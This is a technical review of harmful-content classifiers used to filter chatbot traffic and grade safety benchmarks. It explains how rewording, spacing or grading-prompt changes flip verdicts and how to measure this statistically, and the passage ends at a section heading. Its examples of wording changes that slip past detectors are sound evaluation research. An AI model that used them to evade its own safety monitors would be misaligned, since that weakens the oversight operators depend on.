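# How harmful-content classifiers respond to small changes in wording and to gaps in synthetic data

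## Classifiers, grading prompts and synthetic data

A harmful-content classifier automatically labels a text as harmful or not harmful. Companies that run chatbots use these classifiers to check users' messages and the chatbot's replies, and researchers use them to count how often a model produces harmful replies. Two problems affect both uses. Rewording the text or the classifier's instructions can change the label even when the meaning stays the same. Developers also often train and test classifiers on text written by language models, and that text may lack some kinds of input that real users send.

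*Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization* (2022) defines content moderation as a function f_p(x) that equals 1 if the content x is harmful under a target policy p, and 0 otherwise. The same text can be harmful under one policy and harmless under another, so a classifier must either learn the policy from the labels in its training data or receive it as written instructions.

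Harmful-content classifiers have two jobs, filtering live traffic and scoring benchmarks. In the system card for GPT-5.6, the safety document published with the model, OpenAI reports that it scans certain conversations and blocks unsafe outputs in real time. *HarmBench* (2024) is a benchmark that tests how well models withstand attempts to extract harmful replies. An attack method turns a list of harmful behaviours into test requests, the target model completes each one, and a classifier labels each completion a success or a failure for the attacker. The published attack success rate is the share of completions that the classifier labels successes. OpenAI likewise uses language models to grade replies in the benchmarks it published for GPT-5. Human graders would be preferable, but *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) describes human grading as infeasible at scale.

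*Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy and colleagues, 2024) presents IBM's classifier as both a live guardrail and an evaluator. But error rates from one use do not carry over to the other. OpenAI built its current benchmarks from cases that earlier models handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

### Four kinds of classifier

The oldest kind is the trained moderation model. Developers collect texts, pay people to label them, and train a network to reproduce the labels. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes one that OpenAI built, a small GPT model with one output for each of eight categories, such as self-harm or hate. The model receives only the text, not the policy, so developers must relabel data and retrain it when the policy changes.

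A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to classify requests or replies as safe or unsafe, usually with the policy supplied as text. Inan, Upasani and colleagues (2023), in *Llama Guard*, made one at Meta from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and a dataset of just under 14,000 labelled requests and replies. *Shieldstral* (2026), which presents Mistral AI's 3-billion-parameter guard model, puts the training data at about 54 million samples. On Mistral's set of text benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's open model Shieldstral matches much larger safety models*, it reaches an average F1 of 84.9%, against 84.0% for Qwen3Guard-8B and 69.1% for Llama Guard 4. (F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are correct, with recall, the share of harmful texts flagged.)

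An LLM judge is a general language model with a grading prompt that defines what counts as harmful and how to answer. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) rightly treats the prompt and the model together as the classifier, since changing either gives a different classifier. There is no sharp distinction between LLM judges and guard models. For example, OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes a safety model that takes any written policy and a text, then reasons to a conclusion. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better, and that the reasoning takes time and computing power.

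An activation probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's activations, the long vector of numbers the model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) as it processes a text. The simplest probes multiply each token's vector by learned weights and average the results into one score. The monitored model computes the activations anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that their best probes performed about as well as prompted Gemini 2.5 models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and Google now runs such probes on requests from Gemini users.

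### From a request to a verdict

In a hypothetical case, a user asks a chatbot how to open a neighbour's shed without the key, and the chatbot replies that most shed hinges unscrew from the outside. A guard model has to label the reply.

The operator first assembles the input. Inan and colleagues list four parts: the policy with its categories, a statement of whether to judge the request or the reply, the conversation, and the output format. *Shieldstral* uses three fields: an instruction that sets the context and the strictness, a yes/no question, and the document to judge. In the shed example, the instruction might call for a strict reading, and the question might be "Does this reply help someone enter property without permission?" The document contains the request and the reply, and the rest of the input is the grading prompt.

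The model then computes one number for "yes" and one for "no" as the next token, and a formula turns the pair into a score between 0 and 1:

$$s = \frac{e^{z_{yes}}}{e^{z_{yes}} + e^{z_{no}}}$$

If the two numbers are 1.2 and 0.6, the score is 0.65. Shieldstral classifies a text as harmful when its score is above 0.5, so the verdict is "harmful". The score depends only on the gap between the two numbers, here 0.6. If writing "outbuilding" instead of "shed" lowered the gap by 0.7, to −0.1, the score would drop to 0.48 and the verdict would change. The same shift would lower a score of 0.98 only to 0.96, leaving the verdict unchanged. Operators of an LLM judge that returns only a word have no score, so they cannot tell which verdicts were close.

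A classifier's score can depend on the wording of the operator's grading prompt, the user's request and the chatbot's reply. Trained moderation models and probes have no grading prompt, so only the wording of the request and reply can affect their scores. Wording here includes layout. Shieldstral's developers chose at random from seven families of formats for joining a request to its reply (square brackets, XML-style tags, Markdown and so on). They also paraphrased their instructions and questions so that the model would not depend on one phrasing.

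It also matters whether a classifier judges only the user's request or the chatbot's reply as well. In an example from Inan and colleagues, a user asks how to buy a tiger in America, which is safe, and the chatbot suggests stealing one from a zoo, which is not. A classifier given only the request is unlikely to catch this. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) reports that when Llama Guard 3 had to predict from the request alone whether the whole interaction was unsafe, it flagged 73% of the unsafe interactions, but only about 5% of its flags were correct.

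A classifier's verdict should sometimes change when the policy or the content changes. If the operator runs a course for locksmiths and its policy allows advice about hinges, the classifier should judge the unchanged shed reply harmless. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral* similarly describes content that suits a cybersecurity research tool but is harmful on a mental-health platform. Inan and colleagues trained their classifier to follow such policy changes by deleting every violated category from the policy in some examples and changing the label to "safe". A stricter instruction also changes the policy, and adding that the user had lost the key to their own shed would change the content.

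Using a synonym, a bulleted list or a chattier tone doesn't change the policy or the content, so it shouldn't change the verdict. Markov and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative and may change its prediction when "movie" replaces "film". In grading prompts, paraphrases are harder to distinguish from changes in meaning than one might expect. Replacing "help someone enter" with "encourage someone to enter" in the question about the shed looks like a paraphrase, but the reply helps without encouraging, so a changed verdict would be correct. Counting unwarranted changes in verdict therefore takes care, especially because verdicts can also vary when the input changes only trivially (the noise floor).

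### Misses and false alarms

Eiras and colleagues ran four classifiers on 100 chatbot replies, half of them harmful according to the majority of three human annotators. Their error rates for HarmBench's classifier convert to these counts:

| | Labelled harmful | Labelled safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies | 44 | 6 | 50 |
| Harmless replies | 11 | 39 | 50 |

The false negative rate is the share of harmful texts that the classifier labels safe, here 6 of 50, or 12%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it labels harmful, here 11 of 50, or 22%.

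A filter's operator cares about both missed harmful replies and false alarms. A benchmark reports only the total in the first column, 55 of 100, where the two kinds of error partly cancel. WildGuard, another guard model in the same test, made 7 errors to HarmBench's 17 but would also have reported 55%. ShieldGemma missed 25 harmful replies and raised 5 false alarms, so it would have reported 30%. A reported rate close to the true rate is therefore weak evidence that the individual verdicts are right.

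Raising a classifier's threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Kramár and colleagues set theirs by minimising a weighted sum of the two error rates. They put most of the weight on false alarms because requests for help with cyberattacks closely resemble ordinary requests for help with defence.

The effect of a given error rate depends on prevalence, the true share of texts that are harmful. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of sampled user prompts, or 400 in a million. In a million such prompts, a filter with a 1% false positive rate would raise about 10,000 false alarms on the other prompts. Even if it caught all 400 real cases, about 96% of its flags would be wrong.

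### Synthetic data and distribution shift

Numbers that small also explain much of the appeal of synthetic data, meaning texts written by a language model (the generator) for training or testing. A developer who labelled 10,000 random prompts could expect four about self-harm. Markov and colleagues used GPT-3 to write their first self-harm examples because they could find hardly any public ones. Nearly all activation probes use synthetic training data. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, attributes this to the scarcity of labelled conversations for the concepts that people most want to monitor.

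Privacy is another reason to use synthetic data, because real conversations contain personal details. OpenAI could not release its test set of user traffic for privacy and legal reasons. Synthetic data also takes less human work. For the first round of Granite Guardian's labels, Padhi and colleagues had three people label each of 7,000 request-reply pairs. For Shieldstral, each call to a language model produced a rewritten harmful text, a question the text should trigger and a closely related question it should not. Its developers collected about 4.4 million training samples this way.

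The risk is distribution shift, a difference between the inputs used to train or test a classifier and those it receives later. This can also occur without synthetic data. OpenAI's user traffic in 2022 consisted of long texts, often with worked examples in the prompt, while the public datasets held mostly short texts from sources like Twitter and Wikipedia. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs failed on long ones.

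Markov and colleagues tested how much synthetic text improved a classifier's performance on real traffic. They trained one model on about 90,000 public examples, a second on those plus 69,000 synthetic ones, and a third on all of that plus 60,000 labelled samples of real traffic. They scored each model by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. For hateful content, the score rose from 0.42 to 0.55 with the synthetic data, and to 0.84 with the real data added. For self-harm, it rose from 0.06 to 0.09 and then to 0.62. The synthetic examples targeted specific known weaknesses, and the generators of 2022 were crude by present standards, so the comparison is weak evidence of what a well-planned synthetic set could do today. Still, a similar number of real samples improved the scores far more. The team already doubted whether generated text would be varied enough to match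 real use. Later work calls this coverage, meaning the extent to which a dataset contains, or carries over to, the kinds of input found in use.

### Earlier tests of hate-speech detectors

By 2017, researchers had shown that toxicity detectors handle negations such as "I don't hate trans people" poorly, and by 2018 they were filling sentence templates with the names of different groups to expose bias. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) made this testing systematic in *HateCheck*. They interviewed 21 people at organisations that deal with online hate, and wrote 29 tests containing 3,728 short cases. Each harmless case is a minimal edit of a hateful one, such as "I love immigrants" for "I hate immigrants". Perspective, a commercial detector from Google's Jigsaw unit, caught 98.6% of plainly stated hate but only 74.0% of hateful cases with spaces inserted between letters, which should not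 affect the classification. It correctly classified only 3.8% of statements made harmless by negation, such as "No [group] deserves to die". *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the tests to ten languages, and *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) applied the approach to a general chatbot.

HateCheck also pointed to gaps in training data as a cause. Two of the detectors had the same architecture but were trained on different tweets, and one got 71% of the cases about disabled people right while the other got 37%. Markov and colleagues later found a likely source for one such error. Their model could label the phrase "all immigrants" by itself as hate, and 17 of the 21 training examples that contained the phrase were hateful. Röttger and colleagues cautioned that a good result on their HateCheck tests shows only that a detector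 lacks a particular weakness, and they recommended using the tests to complement testing on real hate speech, not to replace it.

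## How to measure the effect of rewording

To measure the effect of rewording, a tester gives a classifier the same material in two wordings and compares the two verdicts. The tester doesn't need to know the right answer, whereas Röttger and colleagues had to know it for every HateCheck case. A classifier that is wrong both times counts as stable, so accuracy needs a separate test.

### Texts and rewordings

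The tester first chooses the texts and keeps them the same for every wording. For a benchmark, this means collecting the chatbot's replies once and reusing them, because new replies for each wording would mix changes in the chatbot with changes in the classifier. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, had six models answer HarmBench's 400 requests once each, then had one LLM judge grade the stored replies under 12 grading prompts.

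The next step is to reword either the grading prompt or the judged text, but not both at once. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) reworded only the instructions, testing 25 LLM judges on tasks unrelated to harm, such as checking facts. One instruction began "Is this statement factually correct?" and its paraphrase began "Is the following statement accurate?" Both asked for YES or NO, and the statement stayed the same. In an earlier, withdrawn version, one instruction accidentally reversed the meaning of the answers, which inflated every judge's measured disagreement. The same mistake is easy to make in safety work by replacing "Is this harmful?" with "Is this safe?" without swapping the labels.

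Each rewording must then be checked to confirm that it keeps the original meaning, preferably not by the model that wrote it. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) used one small model both to paraphrase chatbot replies and to discard paraphrases that changed the meaning. In a test on sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, only 64% of the pairs this filter accepted had a human rating of at least 4 out of 5. A stricter cut-off raised that share to 92%, but the filter then accepted only 6.5% of the equivalent pairs. Paraphrases written to order are probably equivalent more often than the pairs in that test set, so the error rate in the paper's own data may be lower. But the filter did let some bad pairs through. For example, the paper illustrates an unstable score with "Don't let anyone in" and "Prevent any unauthorized access", which are different instructions.

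Bellibatlu and colleagues checked their pairs with language models, which agreed unanimously, but disregarded the result as circular because the models had consulted the program that generated the pairs. This left them with no independent check. A better routine is to have every pair read by people, or by two models from developers other than the paraphraser's. If there is time to read only some pairs, the readers should see flipped and unflipped pairs mixed together, without knowing which are which.

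The test set also needs some edits that should change the verdict. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) combines paraphrases and layout changes, which a good judge should ignore, with edits that change the correct label. Without these label-changing edits, a classifier that labels everything safe would get a perfect stability score. The withdrawn version of *JudgeSense* had this problem because the correct option always came first, so a judge that always answered "A" looked both stable and accurate.

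### Paired runs and the noise floor

The classifier now judges every text in both wordings, with the same model version and settings. Some outputs will have no usable verdict. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) compares judges only on items for which both gave a readable answer, so that formatting failures don't count as differences in judgement. Testers should also report how many items they dropped under each wording, since a rewording can make the classifier refuse or break the format.

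LLM judges can change their verdicts on identical input, even at temperature zero, where a model should always pick its most probable next token. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) ran four Gemini and Claude judges repeatedly at that setting. Verdicts on individual items varied at rates from 0.13% for Claude Haiku to 5–10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and at about 40% on close calls. A tester who doesn't repeat runs on identical input would attribute this variation to the rewording.

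To measure the noise floor, the tester runs the original a second time and also runs it with a trivial change. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) adds a trailing space and collapses double spaces. *Jagged Judges* (2026) uses ten plain repeats and ten runs with a random string inserted, and reports that 2–9% of frontier judges' verdicts differ. Trained moderation models and activation probes usually return the same score for the same input, so only the trivial edit gives an informative noise floor for them.

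### Counting the flips

Let $y_i$ be 1 if the classifier labels text $i$ harmful in the original wording and 0 if it labels it safe, and let $y'_i$ be the verdict after rewording. Among $n$ texts, $b$ verdicts go from harmful to safe and $c$ go from safe to harmful. The verdict flip rate is

$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[y_i \neq y'_i] = \frac{b+c}{n}$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The noise floor $F_0$ is the same rate for the trivial edit, and $F - F_0$ is the flip rate above noise. The measured harmful rate changes by $(c-b)/n$.

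Here is an invented example with 1,000 texts:

| | Harmful after rewording | Safe after rewording | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful originally | 269 | 31 | 300 |
| Safe originally | 9 | 691 | 700 |
| Total | 278 | 722 | 1,000 |

Rewording changes 40 verdicts, so the flip rate is 4.0%. A trivial edit changes 15 verdicts, so the noise floor is 1.5% and the flip rate above noise is 2.5 percentage points. The harmful rate falls 2.2 points, from 30.0% to 27.8%.

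If 20 verdicts had changed in each direction, the flip rate would still have been 4.0%, but the harmful rate would have stayed at 30.0%. Flips in opposite directions cancel out in a benchmark score, as misses and false alarms do, so testers should report the two counts, $b$ and $c$, separately.

McNemar's test checks whether the harmful rate has really shifted. It uses only the changed verdicts. If the rewording favoured neither direction, each of the 40 changes would be like a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 31 to 9 would occur with a probability of about 0.0007. A common approximation computes

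$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{22^2}{40} = 12.1$$

and gives a probability of about 0.0005. The exact version is safer when few verdicts change. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applied four tests to seven close comparisons between models, and they agreed on six. On the seventh, the approximation gave p = 0.049 and the exact test p = 0.054, on opposite sides of the usual 0.05 limit. The tester should pick the test before looking at the data.

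Pairing makes the comparison much more precise. In the example, the 95% confidence interval for the fall in the harmful rate runs from 1.0 to 3.4 points. If the two rates came from two separate samples of 1,000 texts, the interval would run from −1.8 to 6.2 points, so the tester could not tell whether the rate had fallen or risen.

With 20 flips in each direction, McNemar's test would show no effect, however unstable the classifier. To test whether rewording causes more flips than a trivial edit, one can instead apply the test to whether each text flipped under each change. Suppose that 8 texts flipped under both changes, 32 only under the rewording and 7 only under the trivial edit. A split of 32 to 7 would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tries. The 95% interval for the difference between the two flip rates is 1.3 to 3.7 percentage points.

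A tester who tries many rewordings is likely to find some "significant" result by chance. *When the Judge Changes* uses Holm's correction for its 18 tests, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/18, the next smallest below 0.05/17, and so on until one fails.

### When subtracting noise misleads

Subtracting the noise floor, the rate at which a judge disagrees with itself on repeats of the same prompt, can make a noisy judge look stable. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 on fact-checking through a direct connection and inside an agent program that sent items in batches of fifty. On the direct connection, it agreed with itself on 100% of repeats and 95.6% of reworded prompts, a gap of 4.4 points. Inside the agent program, the figures were 91.0% and 90.0%, so the gap shrank to 1.0 point even though the judge agreed with itself less often in both tests.

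Subtracting the noise floor from the flip rate can hide a large shift in a judge's behaviour. Suppose a judge calls a borderline text harmful 50% of the time under the original prompt and 80% of the time under a paraphrase. Because the original prompt is equally likely to produce either verdict, its verdict differs from that of any other independent run half the time. The flip rate between the two prompts and the noise floor from repeating the original are therefore both 50%, so their difference is zero.

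Repeating the paraphrase as well as the original helps somewhat. Two runs of the original disagree 50% of the time and two runs of the paraphrase disagree 32% of the time, so the average noise floor is 41%, which is 9 points below the 50% flip rate between the wordings. In general, if a text's probability of a harmful verdict is $p$ under one wording and $q$ under the other, the flip rate minus the average noise floor equals $(p-q)^2$. A 30-point shift in probability therefore produces a difference of only 9 points. For a judge this noisy, it is better to run each wording many times and compare the shares of harmful verdicts directly.

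Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret the difference when a judge agrees with itself on less than 90% of repeats. A drawback of this rule is that it selects results by self-agreement, which is one of the two numbers used to calculate the difference. For their task of rating how coherent a summary is, they report an average effect of 18.1 points with the rule and 15.8 without it.

Noise is also a fault in the classifier. If a filter blocks a message because of an extra space, the user is affected even though testers would count the flip as noise. Testers should therefore report the raw flip rate and the noise floor along with the difference between them.

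### Agreement beyond chance

A low flip rate is easy to achieve if nearly all the texts are plainly harmless. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of texts on which the two verdicts agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected if the two sets of verdicts kept their totals but were otherwise unrelated. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. In the example, $p_o$ is 0.96 and $p_e$ is 0.3 × 0.278 + 0.7 × 0.722, or about 0.59, so kappa is 0.90.

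Now suppose the classifier had originally labelled only 40 of the 1,000 texts harmful, with the same 31 and 9 flips. The flip rate is still 4.0%, but kappa drops to 0.29. The rewording reversed 31 of the 40 harmful verdicts, yet the flip rate is low because most of the texts were labelled harmless both times. For filters on real traffic, where harmful texts are rare, kappa or the two separate flip counts are much more informative than the flip rate alone.

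### Many paraphrases, many prompts

Some researchers test several paraphrases of each text and count the text as flipped if any of them changes the verdict. With $k$ paraphrases, and $y_{ij}$ as the verdict on paraphrase $j$ of text $i$, the any-paraphrase flip rate is

$$A_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\,y_{ij} \neq y_i \text{ for at least one } j \leq k\,]$$

Pinneri and Louizos call this measure the "Label Flip Rate". Adding paraphrases can raise the rate but never lower it. If each paraphrase independently has a 2% chance of flipping a verdict, the rate is about 10% with five paraphrases and $1 - 0.98^{15}$, or about 26%, with fifteen. Noise accumulates in the same way, so with a noise floor of 1.5% per edit, fifteen trivial edits would flip about 20% of the texts at least once. An any-paraphrase rate is therefore hard to interpret without the number of paraphrases and a noise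 floor measured with the same number of trivial edits.

Real flips are rarely independent, because borderline texts flip far more often than clear ones. Suppose the classifier's verdict is equally likely to go either way on 4% of texts and never changes on the rest. A single paraphrase then flips about 2% of verdicts, but across fifteen paraphrases only about 4% of texts flip at least once. Reporting both rates shows whether the instability is widespread or confined to a few texts.

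For grading prompts, a benchmark's users mostly want to know how far the final score can move. Zhang measures this by the swing. If $r(m,p)$ is the harmful rate of model $m$ under grading prompt $p$, then

$$\text{swing}(m) = \max_p r(m,p) - \min_p r(m,p)$$

The swing also grows with the number of prompts and can't be negative. Random variation alone would make the highest of 12 rates exceed the lowest, so a swing above zero doesn't prove that wording matters. Zhang resampled the requests to get intervals, but the intervals leave out variation between runs of the judge. A fair estimate of the noise in a swing over 12 prompts would be the swing over 12 repeats of the same prompt.

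Benchmarks also rank models, and Kendall's tau measures how far two rankings agree. With $m$ models there are $m(m-1)/2$ pairs. If two prompts order $C$ of these pairs the same way and $D$ the opposite way, then, ignoring ties,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{m(m-1)/2}$$

Zhang's six models form 15 pairs, so swapping two adjacent models in the ranking lowers tau from 1 to 0.87. The average tau across Zhang's prompts is 0.89, which corresponds to slightly less than one swapped pair. Tau measures only the order of the models, so it would stay at 1 even if a prompt doubled every model's harmful rate.

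### Intervals for related texts

The intervals and tests for the invented example treat the 1,000 texts as unrelated. If the texts were ten versions each of 100 requests, versions of the same request would tend to flip together, and the true uncertainty would be larger. The usual remedy is a cluster bootstrap. The tester draws 100 requests at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and keeps all ten texts and their verdicts for each request drawn. The tester then recomputes the flip rate, repeats this a few thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the flip rates as the interval.

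Data can be grouped at several levels. Bellibatlu and colleagues resampled items, but the 250 items in one of their tasks came from only 50 search topics. When they recomputed their pooled intervals using the source records as the groups, their conclusions held.

The bootstrap works poorly with few groups and rare events. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) resampled 20 items with 84 replies each. For an effect on harmful replies, the ordinary test gave p = 0.025 and the bootstrap gave p = 0.18, because some resamples contained almost no harmful replies. The paper keeps the ordinary test as its main result, but with only 20 items, neither p-value is very reliable. Formulas that assume a bell curve can also be unreliable for small samples, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against using them with fewer than a few hundred data points.

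Resampling texts also doesn't account for variation across paraphrases or classifiers. To make a claim about LLM judges in general, Bellibatlu and colleagues grouped their 25 judges by developer, because models from one company share training data and methods. Treating the judges as independent would have understated the standard errors by a factor of 1.4 to 1.6. With the grouping, they could show an effect larger than 2 points, their threshold for practical importance, on only two of the four tasks.

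They also calculate the smallest effect that each comparison could reliably detect, which is about 2.8 times its standard error. In the invented example, this is 1.7 points for the flip rate above noise. The estimate was below the smallest detectable effect in 36 of their 87 usable combinations of judge and task. They rightly call these results uninformative, since a small estimate from a weak test is poor evidence of stability.

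### High correlations between scores

Some researchers check a judge model by correlating its scores under two wordings of the same prompt. In *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) present a method for training safer models in which GPT-4o rates the harmfulness of outputs from 0 to 1. In an appendix, they paraphrase the judge's instructions (for example, "safety classifier" becomes "automated safety assessor") and report the Pearson correlation between the old and new scores, which is 0.91 for the final response alone, 0.67 for the full output and 0.58 for the reasoning alone. They conclude that the judge behaves consistently.

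A high Pearson correlation between two prompts' scores is weak evidence that the prompts produce the same labels. The correlation measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a rising straight line, regardless of its slope or intercept. If five replies score 0.30, 0.40, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.80 under one prompt, and a second prompt adds 0.15 to every score, the correlation is 1. But at a threshold of 0.5, the first prompt labels two replies harmful and the second labels four. A low correlation doesn't prove that labels changed either. If all scores lie between 0 and 0.2, they can change order without any of them crossing the threshold.

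Hu and colleagues' method selects pairs of outputs whose full scores differ by more than 0.5. A constant offset would do little damage because it cancels out of the difference. A change of scale could remove pairs from the training data even if the correlation were still 1. For example, if a new prompt halved every score, a difference of 0.7 would shrink to 0.35 and the pair would be dropped. The correlation of 0.67 is more worrying because it concerns the scores used to select the pairs, and a straight line accounts for only about 44% of the variation in them (0.67 squared).

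The appendix gives no sample size, average shift or noise floor, so readers can't tell how much of the disagreement comes from the wording. Both prompts also had GPT-4o give each output a true-or-false verdict, and counting how many verdicts changed between the prompts would have shown the effect of the wording directly.

### What zero flips can rule out

If the true flip rate is $f$, the probability of seeing no flips in $n$ unrelated texts is $(1-f)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest flip rate that the result leaves plausible:

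$$f_{max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Finding no flips in 1,000 texts rules out flip rates above about 0.3%. With 100 texts, it rules out only rates above 3%, and with 25 texts, only rates above 11%.

In Zhang's results, the harassment category has 25 requests, and its harmful rate was 0% under all 12 prompts. The bootstrap interval for the swing runs from 0.0 to 0.0, which understates the uncertainty because resampling 25 requests with no changes can only produce samples with no changes. Counting each request as one unit, the data are still consistent with a change of verdict on up to 11% of similar requests.

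The replies in that category were also all safe, and Zhang cautions that this may explain the apparent robustness. If they were mostly clear refusals, a tester can learn little from them about how the judge would classify borderline harassment. Ruling out a flip rate of 1% takes about 300 unrelated texts without a flip, and enough of them must be borderline for a flip to be possible.

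## Rewording the instructions given to the classifier

Zhang tried to vary the wording of the grading prompt, such as the judge's role and the procedure, without changing the definition of harm. In all 12 prompts, a reply was harmful if it gave specific, actionable information enabling the behaviour the user had asked for, and not harmful if it refused, redirected the user or stayed general. If phrasing made no difference, the judge would have marked about the same share of replies harmful with each prompt.

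### Twelve prompts with one definition

The prompts combine two structures with two framings. Atomic prompts tell the judge to split the reply into separate claims and assess each one, while holistic prompts ask for one overall judgement. Identity prompts give the judge a persona, such as a senior AI safety evaluator, and neutral prompts state only the task. Zhang wrote three versions of each combination, v1, v2 and v3. For example, the neutral holistic v2 begins "Assess AI responses for potential harmfulness", and v3 begins "Determine whether AI responses contain harmful content".

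Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge throughout. It graded replies from DeepSeek V3, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5, MiniMax M2, GPT-4.1 and Sonnet 4.6 itself, and 27,485 of its 28,812 outputs contained a readable verdict. These are the percentages of DeepSeek V3's replies that it labelled harmful:

| | v1 | v2 | v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic, identity | 15.3 | 13.3 | 33.3 |
| Atomic, neutral | 21.1 | 17.8 | 35.1 |
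| Holistic, identity | 29.0 | 23.0 | 37.4 |
| Holistic, neutral | 31.8 | 20.3 | 37.5 |

One of the six models rated 13.3% of replies harmful under one prompt and 37.5% of the same replies harmful under another, a swing of 24.2 points (95% interval 20.4 to 28.7). Most of that swing comes from surface wording, since it was still 20.1 points among the prompts in the first row, which share the same structure and persona framing. The overall swing was 18.6 points for GLM-5, 17.1 for Sonnet, 13.8 for Kimi, 4.2 for MiniMax and 2.1 for GPT-4.1. Across the six models, the overall swing averaged 13.4 points, and the largest swing within one row averaged 10.8. The features Zhang had expected to matter had smaller effects. The average harmful rate was 13.6% for holistic prompts against 10.7% for atomic ones, and 12.9% for neutral prompts against 11.4% for those with a persona.

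The v3 prompts account for much of the effect. Averaged over all models and rows, the harmful rate was 17.0% with v3, 11.0% with v1 and 8.4% with v2. The v3 persona, a "seasoned content safety specialist", which Zhang suggests as a possible reason for the strictness, doesn't explain it well, because the neutral v3 prompts have no persona and are just as strict. The wording of these neutral prompts doesn't look strict either. If anything, "potential harmfulness" in the v2 prompts sounds broader, yet the models flagged fewer replies with v2.

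The swing may come from a difference elsewhere in the prompts. Zhang's appendix prints the 12 system prompts but only describes the user messages. None of the printed prompts contains the definition of harm, so it was presumably in the user messages. If their wording also differed between v1, v2 and v3, the judge may have been given slightly different definitions. The swing would still be real, but it would be harder to attribute to style alone. A rerun with identical user messages would settle this with little work.

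Random variation is too small to explain the large swings. Zhang didn't repeat any prompt, but suppose 10% of 400 verdicts flipped at random in either direction, the top of the range that *Pinned and Still Unstable* found for an earlier Sonnet judge. The harmful rate would then typically move by about 1.6 points between two runs, and the swing over 12 runs would be between 3 and 4 points. That is enough to cover GPT-4.1's swing but nowhere near DeepSeek's. The unreadable outputs, which Zhang left out, are also too few to matter much, since no prompt lost more than 5.4% of its verdicts. (The appendix has a check on this, but it starts from a swing of 6.4 points for GLM-5 instead of 18.6, so it seems to use data from a different run.)

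GPT-4.1's harmful rate never rose above 5.2%, so its low swing, like the zero swing for harassment, may only reflect clear refusals. MiniMax's rate was 2.1–4.2% under most atomic prompts and at most 0.5% under every holistic one, the reverse of the pattern for the other models. So whether a prompt is strict or lenient can depend on which model wrote the replies.

Zhang's study has no human labels, so it shows that the prompts give different results but not whether 13.3% or 37.5% is closer to the truth for DeepSeek. Zhang accepts this and calls the benchmarks under-specified rather than inaccurate. One of the 12 prompts may match human judgement very well, and the v3 prompts could be catching harmful replies that the others miss.

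### Rankings held up better than rates

Many readers of a benchmark care more about which model is safer than about the exact rate. Zhang's prompts produced similar rankings, with a mean Kendall's tau of 0.89, but models in the middle of the table often changed places. GLM-5 and Sonnet did so in 83.6% of bootstrap resamples, Kimi and Sonnet in 67.9%, and GPT-4.1 and Kimi in 55.8%.

These percentages make the ranking look less stable than it is. Zhang counts a resample as a reversal if any two of the 12 prompts disagree about the order of a pair, so two models with similar rates will nearly always be counted as reversing. The published rates give 180 comparisons (15 pairs of models under 12 prompts). Only three go against the usual order, by 1.8, 0.6 and 0.2 points, and another three are tied to one decimal place. All three reversals involve Sonnet, whose position is doubtful anyway because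 it was grading its own replies. DeepSeek was the least safe model under every prompt.

Changing the classifier's prompt changed the gaps between models far more than their order. DeepSeek's harmful rate exceeded GPT-4.1's by 10.1 points under the atomic identity v2 prompt and by 32.3 points under the holistic neutral v3 prompt. A developer could truthfully report either gap. Zhang's data therefore support claims about which model is safer much better than claims about how much safer it is.

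### Does a different judge matter more?

Zhang's second experiment used three judges. Sonnet graded with the atomic v1 and v2 prompts, MiniMax M2 with the holistic v1 and v2 prompts, and GLM-5 with all the v3 prompts. GLM-5 had the highest average harmful rate, 14.2%, against 8.6% for MiniMax and 7.9% for Sonnet. Because each judge used different prompts, GLM-5's higher rate could come from the v3 prompts rather than from GLM-5 being a stricter judge.

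But GLM-5 used the v3 prompts, and Sonnet was also strict with those. In the main experiment, Sonnet averaged 17.0% with the v3 prompts and 11.6% with the prompts that MiniMax used. On matched prompts, Sonnet was therefore about 3 points stricter than each of the other two models. Moving from the v2 to the v3 prompts changed Sonnet's average by more than 8 points, so for this benchmark and these judges, changing the prompt affected the average rate more than changing the model did. However, mean kappa between configurations fell from 0.62 with one judge to 0.47 with three, so the judges probably disagreed about which replies were harmful even where their totals were close.

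### Most of the swing comes from copyright

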